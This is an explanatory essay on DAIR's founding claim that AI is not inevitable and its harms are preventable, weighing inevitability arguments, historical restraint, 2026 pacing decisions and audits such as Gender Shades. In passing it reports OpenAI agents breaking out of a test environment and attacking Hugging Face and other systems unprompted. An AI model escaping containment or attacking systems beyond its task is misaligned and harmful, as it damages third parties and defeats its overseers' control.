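# "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable": the founding statement of the DAIR Institute

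## What does the statement say, and where does it come from?

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a nonprofit research organisation that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched on 2 December 2021. It studies how artificial intelligence affects the people with the least say over it, and works on alternatives. On its "About" page, DAIR calls itself "rooted in the belief that AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable". In the same sentence, it adds that AI "can be beneficial" when "its production and deployment include diverse perspectives and deliberate processes". People who quote the sentence usually leave out this third part.

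That ending makes the sentence read less like a case against AI and more like a set of terms on which DAIR would accept it. DAIR did intend to build some AI. At the launch, Code for Science & Society (CS&S), the nonprofit that sponsored DAIR as a project, announced that the institute would foster AI systems "created by and for Black people in the US and Africa".

DAIR explains the statement lower on its "About" page. It writes that AI "is not always the solution" and that people should not treat it as inevitable. The institute wants to use AI for people's benefit where it can, to warn of potential harms, and to "block it when it creates more harm than good". DAIR therefore counts blocking AI, as well as engineering it better, as a way of preventing harm. The explanation is softer on inevitability than the statement itself, because people could follow the advice not to treat AI as inevitable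 without being sure that it isn't. DAIR does not define "AI" in the passage, so the claim could cover the whole field or only the products that companies now sell.

### Gebru and Google

Gebru was born in Ethiopia to Eritrean parents and worked at Apple and Microsoft before joining Google in 2018. That year she co-wrote a study that found racial and gender bias in facial recognition software. She also co-founded Black in AI, a group that promotes Black employment and leadership in the field. According to Communications of the ACM, she joined Google "intent on changing the system from within". She led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

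In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Today's chatbots run on them. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings words together by probability without understanding them. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, later summarised Gebru's objections that only rich organisations can afford such models, that the text developers scrape includes offensive material, and that the models can misunderstand and mistranslate. Gebru told the Associated Press in *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022) that she and her co-authors had seen a "rush to adopt larger and larger language models" and wanted to warn people against it.

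Google managers asked Timnit Gebru to retract the paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021). On 2 December 2020 she tweeted that she had been "immediately fired", as quoted in Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). Google said that she had resigned. The TWIML AI Podcast's introduction to its episode *Daring to DAIR* (2022) used the joke word "resignated" for her departure.

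Accounts of the cause also vary a little, even among those that take her side on the firing. NISO's speaker biography, *Dr. Timnit Gebru*, says Google fired her after she raised "issues of discrimination in the workplace". She told the Associated Press that "part of what happened" had to do with the paper. These accounts are compatible, but the common shorthand that Google fired her over a paper simplifies her own account. She also doubted that the paper would have drawn much notice had she kept her job.

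### The launch

DAIR opened exactly a year after the tweet, and Gebru made the date part of the message. The headline of the press release, DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), includes the words "Ouster from Google". She told Wired, in an interview that SiliconANGLE reported the same day, that "instead of fighting from the inside" she wanted to offer a model of an independent institution with different incentives.

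DAIR's funding came from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The release does not give the amount. Tech Brew and *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (The Next Web, 2021) both report $3.7 million, while *Corporate Ethics Counterbalance*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports $3 million in grants from the four funders. The figures may differ because the outlets counted different things.

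In the release, the head of each funder welcomed the institute. Darren Walker of Ford hoped to see technology meet "its potential to challenge inequality". John Palfrey of MacArthur spoke of the racism that AI can reinforce, and Allison Scott of the Kapor Center of algorithms "riddled with bias in design and deployment". Mark Malloch-Brown of Open Society wanted accountability and fairness "baked into future AI projects". All four support DAIR's view of AI's harms and benefits, but none discusses whether AI is inevitable. Malloch-Brown assumes there will be future AI projects, and the four statements give little sign that the institute they were funding reserved the right to block AI outright.

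Journalists were friendly to DAIR and wrote a lot about Google. Tech Brew reported "much fanfare in the tech community" and said DAIR hoped to eventually earn income from ethics consulting. The Next Web described a plan to "wrench AI research out of big tech's grasp". The Washington Post's *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (2021) put the firing before the institute in its headline.

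Gebru has worried about depending on foundations since then. In a December 2023 post for DAIR's second anniversary, she told supporters that the institute would sooner or later upset someone powerful in the nonprofit world, putting all her colleagues' jobs at risk along with her own. She hoped to try other sources of income within two years. MacArthur, at least, has kept funding DAIR. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records an $800,000 grant in 2025 for general running costs.

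### The wording and its date

The sentence "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable" does not appear in the press release, but similar wording does. DAIR wrote in the release that Gebru believes "the harms embedded in AI technology are preventable". It then gave the condition about diverse perspectives and deliberate processes almost word for word, but ended by saying that AI can then work "for people, rather than against them". The release mentions inevitability only in a quotation from Gebru, who said AI "needs to be brought back down to earth" because its elevation to a "superhuman level" makes people think of it as "both inevitable and beyond our control". She was describing how hype affects its audience, whereas the "About" page makes the larger, unqualified claim that "AI is not inevitable".

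The sentence nevertheless goes back to the same day. CS&S quoted it in full, including the third part, in its notice welcoming DAIR, and attributed it to Gebru. The notice is undated but refers to "today's launch", which was on 2 December 2021. Information Age's report on the launch offers some further support. It paraphrases the belief and then quotes a line that Gebru "wrote on the organisation's website", about research that reflects "our lived experiences". That line comes directly after the founding sentence on the "About" page, so the whole passage was very probably online from the start. The attribution to Gebru personally comes from CS&S, though nobody seems to have disputed it.

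Information Age also changed DAIR's claim to "the widespread use of AI is not inevitable". This is easier to defend than the original, because someone could accept that AI is here to stay and still dispute how widely it has to be used.

DAIR still had the sentence on its "About" page in September 2025, and the MacArthur Foundation copied it in full into the description of that year's grant. Other sources use newer wording. *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, a profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, describes DAIR as a group of academics, activists and engineers "who believe in technology that benefits everyone". The broadcaster Democracy Now! introduced the institute in much the same terms in *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an interview with Gebru that August. An unofficial copy of DAIR's homepage from 2025 has that line too, along with a revised explanation. It says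 AI is "seldom the solution", rather than "not always", and that people should not treat AI's "advance" as inevitable. The copy may not be reliable, but if it is accurate, DAIR has grown more doubtful that AI is useful and more careful about what exactly is not inevitable.

### Repetitions from 2022 to 2026

The word-for-word repetitions come from institutions, namely DAIR (on its own page), CS&S and the MacArthur Foundation. In interviews and talks, Gebru tends to paraphrase the idea, and her emphasis has changed over the years.

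DAIR's *"AI" Is Not Inevitable*, an undated zine (a small illustrated booklet), is the publication closest to a slogan. Its title is the statement's first claim, and its text is Gebru's words from the press release, spread over drawings. A masked giant with dollar signs for eyes shouts "AI everything or else!", and one of three tiny figures standing on the Earth answers "Um, why?" The closing pages use Gebru's milder phrase from the release, "we can get in front of these harms", and the word "preventable" does not appear in the zine.

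In DAIR's first year, Gebru talked mostly about the power to refuse to build a system. She told the Associated Press in March 2022 that the institute wants to involve communities at the margins so that they can benefit from AI, and that when a system ought not to exist, DAIR's researchers "can say, 'Well, this should not be built.'" She wanted a law that would make technology companies prove their products harmless, as drug companies must. In the same interview, she conceded that harmful uses of face recognition and surveillance were "increasing rather than decreasing", despite wider awareness and several local bans on police use. That is hard to reconcile with "preventable", unless the word means only that prevention is possible.

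Timnit Gebru gave a lecture at Stanford University on 4 May 2022. Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), a report from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a comparison she borrowed from the scholar Chris Gilliard. When people learned what asbestos does to health, they regulated it rather than declaring its use inevitable. "Just because it's out there doesn't mean we can't get rid of it," she said. Most of the lecture was about institutions. She said that the field grew out of military research and then passed to corporations, and that people asked about its social value only afterwards. She compared this to building a tank and then asking whether it could plough, and advised against building the tank at all.

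By DAIR's second anniversary, the idea appeared alongside a planned series called Possible Futures, in which DAIR's staff and friends would write short speculative pieces about the technology people might have if they dropped "the assumption that the tech we currently have is inevitable". Gebru was also arguing that people needed to focus on real harms "rather than imagined 'existential risks'", meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Chatbots had become a mass product by then, and warnings about such risks had reached newspapers and parliaments. The January 2024 episode of Tech Won't Save Us, *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, covered similar subjects: a year of AI hype, and how AI companies had shaped regulation.

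Gebru restated the first claim most fully in June 2025, in a podcast interview with the technology policy writer Anika Collier Navaroli. She told Navaroli in *Through to Thriving* (2025) that schools teach the history of technology as a sequence from horses to steam engines to cars to self-driving cars, but "there is no natural progression of things". She said that what gets built depends on who has the resources to carry out what they imagine. She applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or emerging system able to do the full range of human cognitive work, although definitions vary. She had wondered why people in the industry were "obsessed" with AGI, and had looked for the ideas behind the obsession.

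In that conversation, she described how she would change a talk she gave in 2017. She had used the example of seat belts, which car companies resisted and which took a long time to become normal. If she gave the talk again, she said, she would instead ask how cars came to dominate transport and whose idea that was. The seat belt example illustrates the claim that harms are preventable, while the question about cars concerns the claim about inevitability, which had clearly come to interest her more by 2025.

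Gebru appeared often in the press in 2026, usually on related subjects. In May she was on Stacey Abrams's podcast for Crooked Media, *How Anxious Should You Be About AI?* (2026), where they discussed economic uncertainty, the motives of technology leaders and the chance of a more hopeful future. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, from the July issue, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that research incentives must come from somewhere other than corporations or the military. An August interview with Democracy Now! covered bias in the text that AI systems learn from. She returned to the programme on 1 October for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) to discuss regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulations to suit itself. She accused the heads of the big AI companies of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful,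 superintelligent". This is nearly the same complaint as the one about a "superhuman level" in the 2021 press release, although AI systems had changed enormously in those five years.

The occasion for the October interview was the Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel". On 30 September the Right Livelihood foundation in Stockholm named Gebru one of the year's four winners, along with the Pakistani lawyer Jalila Haider, the Rural Women's Assembly of Southern Africa and the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association. The Associated Press covered the announcement in *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) cites Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency". The citation does not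 include the founding sentence, but "rooted" and "lived experience" also appear on the "About" page, and "human agency" comes close to what DAIR means by denying that AI is inevitable. Right Livelihood's *2026 Award Presentation* (2026) lists the ceremony for 1 December, the day before DAIR's fifth anniversary.

Gebru has also written a book, *Deep Unlearning*, due in February 2027. She told Navaroli that its working title, *The View from Somewhere*, alluded to the feminist scholar Donna Haraway's criticism of science presented as having no point of view.

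## Is AI inevitable?

People who call AI inevitable may mean that somebody was always going to invent some kind of AI, that a particular system will be built at a particular scale and put to a particular use, or that public resistance is pointless. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the others. They can think that chatbots were bound to appear and still expect a town to be able to keep out a data centre, or a hospital to keep chatbots away from its patients.

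DAIR writes mostly about particular uses of AI and about resistance. Its first full-time employees wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a "better future for AI is possible", and they objected to AI development by organisations whose practices hurt marginalised communities and the environment. At DAIR's first anniversary, Dylan Baker gave a short talk called "Nobody owns our techno-future", which DAIR describes as a reminder that "the current 'AI' reality is not inevitable". A year later, in her anniversary post for DAIR, Gebru praised a colleague for showing that organisations like his outperform Big Tech's "one model for everything". Even in the zine titled *"AI" Is Not Inevitable*, DAIR looks forward to AI "research, development, and deployment" rooted in communities, a future in which people still build AI. DAIR's promise to block harmful AI also assumes that such AI can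 be blocked.

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, sounds more radical in her Bianet interview, *‘We need not AI but technology that works for people’*. The headline seems to reject AI altogether, but Bianet also describes her as aiming to build AI that puts social benefit first.

The statement would be making a much stronger claim if it denied that anybody had to invent AI. For AI in the broad sense, that denial would no longer matter, because the field has existed since the 1956 Dartmouth summer project for which John McCarthy coined the term. For systems that don't exist yet, such as AGI on most definitions, the denial would mean that every company and government able to build them could hold back indefinitely, since a single defector would be enough to create the technology. That would require far more than keeping one product out of one city's police force.

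The meaning of "AI" is also in some doubt. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people use the term as if it named a coherent set of technologies, when it does not. Gebru has called AI a "brand" and "more of a marketing term". If they are right, neither "AI is inevitable" nor "AI is not inevitable" has a definite subject. Either claim can be tested only if it specifies a system or use.

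### The case for inevitability

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all jobs, has published an unusually pure version of this view. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

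Barnett and colleagues begin with technologies that people invented more than once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. European and Aztec civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, yet he found irrigation, street grids, standing armies and a bureaucracy that collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that once the prerequisites for a technology exist, somebody soon invents it. They think large language models fit the pattern. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

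This is good evidence that no single inventor matters much, but weaker evidence about what happens when a society wants to hold back, since nobody was trying to stop aluminium. To address this, Barnett and colleagues turn to competition. They argue that restraint is easy when a technology has a cheap substitute, as nuclear power had in coal and gas, and that the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and failed within five years. AI could in principle do any task, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

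They argue that the same pressure will push companies from tools that help workers to machines that replace them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible", and claim only that we can't give it up entirely. That leaves a lot of room for what DAIR wants. They also predict that machines will take over virtually all jobs, which is a claim about a particular use of AI. Their examples of telephones and aluminium aren't enough to support that prediction, which rests almost wholly on the argument from competition.

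Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, took a similar view of invention in January 2026. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", because the method for building it is simple and if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast.

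This last point is the race argument. Suppose several developers would all prefer to go more slowly. Each knows that if it slows down alone, its rivals will carry on, so it will lose its position and the technology will arrive at almost the same time anyway. So each carries on at a pace that none of them wanted. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Olson and Schechner quoted the company's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic added that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", which would make cheating on an agreement hard to detect.

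The race argument is more persuasive than the stream analogy, but it differs in kind because it describes developers making choices based on what they expect the others to choose. An agreement that the parties could check and enforce would change those expectations. Kulveit, replying to the Mechanize essay, makes the related objection that humanity is not very coordinated at present but could become more so, and could then choose among technologies. He may be too hopeful about how soon this could happen. Still, the difficulty he and Anthropic describe is political rather than a law of nature, though it could be very hard to overcome.

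### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has looked for cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his essay on the subject, includes nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. A longer list had about 160 candidates, although Maas warned that many needed much more analysis. Some of the technologies were probably just bad ideas. He also points to a bias that makes such cases seem rarer than they are, because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they planned but never built.

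Barnett and colleagues themselves call human cloning a "genuine counterexample". After Dolly the cloned sheep was born in 1996, many governments outlawed cloning to produce a child. Attempts on animals also failed so often that trying it on people looked reckless. The restraint has held for about a generation. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so we can learn little about AI from its absence. That's a fair reply, but they had already set nuclear power aside because it had substitutes. Excluding both leaves a narrow class of technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages, with nuclear weapons as the main example.

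The history of nuclear weapons does not clearly support the claim that AI is inevitable. By Maas's count, states considered or started 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Treaties, cost and protection by allies influenced these decisions to different degrees in each country, and most of the decisions have lasted. Even the leading rivals did without some weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and nobody built the bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Restraint did not prevent the invention of nuclear weapons, but it has been much more successful at limiting who has them and what kinds exist.

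Two of Maas's cases concern AI itself, and they are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop it. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Early neural networks, the precursors of today's systems, may have been delayed by decades because funding and hardware favoured a rival approach. In both cases institutional choices greatly affected the timing, but the technology came back.

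How well the other cases apply to AI depends mostly on money. Maas found that developers gave up more readily when a project was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the whole line of work, or when the public was averse to the technology. In 2022 he judged all of these conditions weak or absent for AI. The commercial ones have weakened since then, because AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Public aversion has grown, at least towards data centres. On balance, the historical cases give little reason to expect the world to give up AI, but much better reason to think that people can refuse particular versions of it.

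People also have some say over the incentives. Dave Karpf, who writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", argues that emerging technologies follow the money, and that regulation helps determine where the money is. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says that household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago. Families would presumably have bought refrigerators either way. Gebru's question about who made cars dominant is similarly worth asking even if some form of motor transport was inevitable.

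### Who is deciding?

Gebru's own argument is more about responsibility than history. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (Pringle, 2023), she said that "it's humans who decide whether all this should be done or not". She objected to talk of language models that might one day think for themselves, because it "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". Such talk lets the builders blame a powerful machine for what they made for profit.

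She explained how this happens in more detail in Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*. She argued that if a company persuades people that its product has a will of its own, they focus on the product and overlook the company that built it, the customer who deployed it and the regulator who allowed it. She blamed corporations, and also researchers for giving their fields aspirational names such as "neural networks" and "computer vision".

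Luke Drago makes a similar complaint about Mechanize. Writing for the Cosmos Institute, he calls its position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who is saved and who is damned. Drago considers this position much stronger than ordinary determinism, which treats technology as a central driver of history but not the only one. He also thinks the position serves as an excuse, since nobody can blame a company for speeding up what would happen anyway. Barnett and colleagues don't rely entirely on this excuse, because they also argue that full automation would be good. But they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable".

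None of this refutes the claim that AI is inevitable. A belief can be convenient for a company and still be true, and if rivals really would build the same system a few months later, naming the people in charge does not delay it. But Gebru does show that inevitability would not excuse those people. A firm that dumps waste in a river is responsible for it even if the firm next door would have done the same. Her argument also applies to the many decisions that competition doesn't settle, such as which data to use, whom to pay for labelling it, and whether to sell the result to the police.

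### The evidence of 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, five Ohio towns, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A poll the month before the vote found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

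These votes are strong evidence against the claim that resistance is pointless. A company that wanted to build in Piqua now has to go elsewhere, but it can still do so, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centres in operation. The voters were also not deciding whether AI should exist. They were worried about water, electricity, noise and land, among other things. Amodei had complained in January that the backlash against AI was unfocused, and named data-centre bans among the proposals that would not address the real concerns. He has a point if the concern is how powerful AI becomes, but a ban works quite well for a resident who doesn't want a noisy generator next door.

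State politics may matter more than the town votes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a Texas election in which winning Democrats campaigned on data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, newly elected to the US Senate, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Texas legislators created this incentive and could repeal it, although Barnett and colleagues write of "unavoidable economic incentives".

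Figures on adoption and investment support the case that AI is inevitable. More than a billion people use AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed over $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It is too late to prevent the invention of AI as it exists now. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls its wide use "already a fact", but adds that AI's meaning will depend on the uses that humans design. The spending makes it likely that companies will build at enormous scale and gives them a strong reason to fight anyone who objects, but it does not make any particular use certain. The five companies could also cut back their commitments, though doing so would be expensive.

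In September Amodei changed his position, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which AI becomes more capable. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He said that pacing did not mean halting. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company first wanted better security and better alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

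Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run shows that a leading company can decide when to build a particular system, even in the middle of a race. The delay seems to have very little effect on when more powerful AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research.

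Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and said that Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. But if the model is roughly right, the race argument holds up well in the case of a single company acting alone.

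Many companies have yet to make a serious attempt to slow AI down together, so the claim that it is inevitable remains untested. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists the head of Google DeepMind as a supporter and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as an opponent. Karpf doubts that an industry racing for market share will restrain itself without government enforcement. Amodei still rejects a full stop, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

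Lifland, who would like a pause as soon as possible, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that slowing down for so long would require an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as answering that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Both views imply that governments can affect the pace of AI, and Amodei conceded much less than that in January.

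## Can the harms of AI be prevented?

The Ohio towns that banned data centres used the simplest way to prevent a harm, which is to refuse what causes it. DAIR counts refusal among its methods, but much of what Gebru and her colleagues propose applies earlier, when people are still deciding what to build. They have described these proposals separately over several years, and taken together the proposals look a lot like ordinary engineering practice.

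### From purpose to liability

A developer should begin by choosing a purpose together with the people the system will affect. Gebru said in Fortune (2022) that she wanted DAIR to be distributed because people in certain places "just can't influence the actions of tech companies". Hanna says in Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* that DAIR starts with people the industry has usually left out, such as disabled people and people on low incomes. Gebru also sees a practical reason to begin this way, because she thinks a developer who starts by asking whether a method works everywhere ends up with "something that doesn't work well for anybody".

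The next step is to document the data. Gebru used to design circuits, where components come with a datasheet that explains what the manufacturer tested and where the part is safe to use. A part that suits a railway may be unfit for life support. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she complains that AI developers build a model and "just send it out into the world". She and her colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record what a dataset contains, how its makers collected it and what it is suitable for. In a later paper, she and Mitchell proposed model cards, which list the tests developers ran on a finished model.

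Gebru came to think that papers like these would not change much by themselves. Proper documentation might take five employees instead of one, and three years instead of a month, and she told The Markup that inside a company "it's just not going to happen". Managers also have a reason not to look for bias, since they would have to fix whatever they found. This is why she wants a law that would put the burden of proof on companies.

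It is less clear how much a company would have to prove. Gebru told The Markup that she wanted proof that companies "have done impact assessment tests". She has also proposed a stricter rule, that companies prove their products are harmless. When Communications of the ACM asked about this rule, she replied that every other industry has to do that, but her examples were food, toys, cars and medicine, whose makers "have to warn people about potential harms". A company could run the tests, print the warning and still sell something harmful. Even drug regulators approve medicines with serious side effects if the benefits are greater. DAIR's promise to block AI that does more harm than good is closer to this standard, and more realistic than requiring proof of harmlessness.

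Gebru wants companies to be held accountable when their products cause harm. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in the incident Amodei cited in September. In *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), Gebru said that OpenAI's researchers had trained the model to exploit security flaws and then tested it without isolating it properly, so people should ask why the testers had not secured the environment.

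The Paper also asked Gebru about a US naval patrol that nearly boarded a merchant ship because of a false AI-generated report that it carried nuclear material. An officer noticed the error at the last moment. She divided the responsibility between a company that promotes an unreliable product for unsuitable work and a user who acts on its output without checking. She thinks some of the law needed for this already exists. She told Democracy Now! that technology leaders are lobbying for self-regulation to avoid being held "liable through existing laws".

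Liability prevents harm only indirectly, by giving companies a reason to be careful. It works poorly when a harm is spread across so many people that nobody has lost enough to sue, and it comes too late for anyone shot by a boarding party that made a mistake.

### Can anyone test a machine for everything?

In a 2024 paper that is mostly about the ideologies behind AGI, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can test a system for safety if it has a defined purpose, but not if it is supposed to do everything. This is partly because AGI has no agreed definition, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out, so testers have no specification to test against.

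Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, explains the argument with speech recognition. A speech recognition system should turn speech into the same words in writing, so a tester knows what a correct result looks like. ChatGPT accepts any input and "can produce any kind of output". She concludes that building AI this way, without a well-defined task, is "never going to be safe". She compares it to designing one vehicle to carry any number of passengers, or helicopters, by land or sea.

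Gebru's main example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that both transcribes speech and translates between languages. Doctors have used it for patient notes, and it sometimes makes up whole passages. In one case it turned a remark about someone wearing a necklace into a report of a killing with a "terror knife". Gebru says that older speech recognition made mistakes but did not make up passages like this. She adds that without a saved recording, nobody can find out what the speaker said.

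Whisper is an awkward example, though, because its task is fairly narrow. Anyone with the recording can compare it with the transcript, which supports Gebru's view that a defined task makes faults easier to see. But OpenAI still released the model and doctors still used it, so defining a task doesn't ensure that anyone will test the model or act on the results.

The obvious reply to Gebru and Torres is that people do test general models. Developers and outside evaluators give them tasks to check for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. A hospital can also test a general model only for the use it has in mind. We already accept general-purpose products, such as computers and kitchen knives, that nobody has tested for every use.

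Gebru told The Paper that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had not done a real audit in its work on models going out of control. She said that METR shared funders and a social circle with the companies, and that experienced security specialists should inspect the companies' practices instead. This may be a good reason to want other auditors, but it doesn't show that an audit is impossible. Any auditor can test only a sample of tasks, and the results reveal only so much about other tasks. Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can show a general model to be safe in every use. The conclusion that such a model is "never going to be safe" is stronger, and it would need evidence that general models do more harm than narrow ones in the same job.

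In an interview with WIRED in September 2026, Gebru compared a misbehaving model to a collapsed bridge, where people ask who built it. The comparison works well for assigning responsibility. It is less helpful to someone trying to build a safe model, because engineers know what load a bridge must carry and how steel fails, and nobody understands large language models nearly as well. Gebru could reply that someone who doesn't know how to make a bridge stand up shouldn't open it to traffic. That would be consistent, but it is a reason to keep general models off the market rather than a way to make them safe.

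Lawmakers have chosen to regulate general-purpose models rather than keep them off the market. Gebru worried about an exception for "general purpose models" while the European Union was preparing its AI Act, but the law now covers them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. In the United States, AI companies signed a voluntary safety standard at the White House on 29 September, which Gebru dismissed as a performance.

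### Facial analysis

The best evidence that people can prevent AI's harms comes from work Gebru did before founding DAIR. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing sets of test photographs were no use for comparing skin types, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of another. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

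The products misidentified the gender of up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. The MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* web page points out that random guessing would be right half the time. The pictures were also easy, with steady light and people facing the camera. The products had a single, well-defined task, and anyone could have found the problem by counting the errors for each group separately.

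All three companies released new versions within about seven months of the audit, and Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested them again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but at IBM it only halved, from 34.4 to 16.7. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the test photographs, so the companies could not simply have trained their software on them.

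Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5 percent. This suggests that publicly naming a company helps, although nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Buolamwini also concluded that the improvements rule out physics as the core of the problem, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. Companies that could fix most of the problem in a few months could have prevented most of it before they sold anything.

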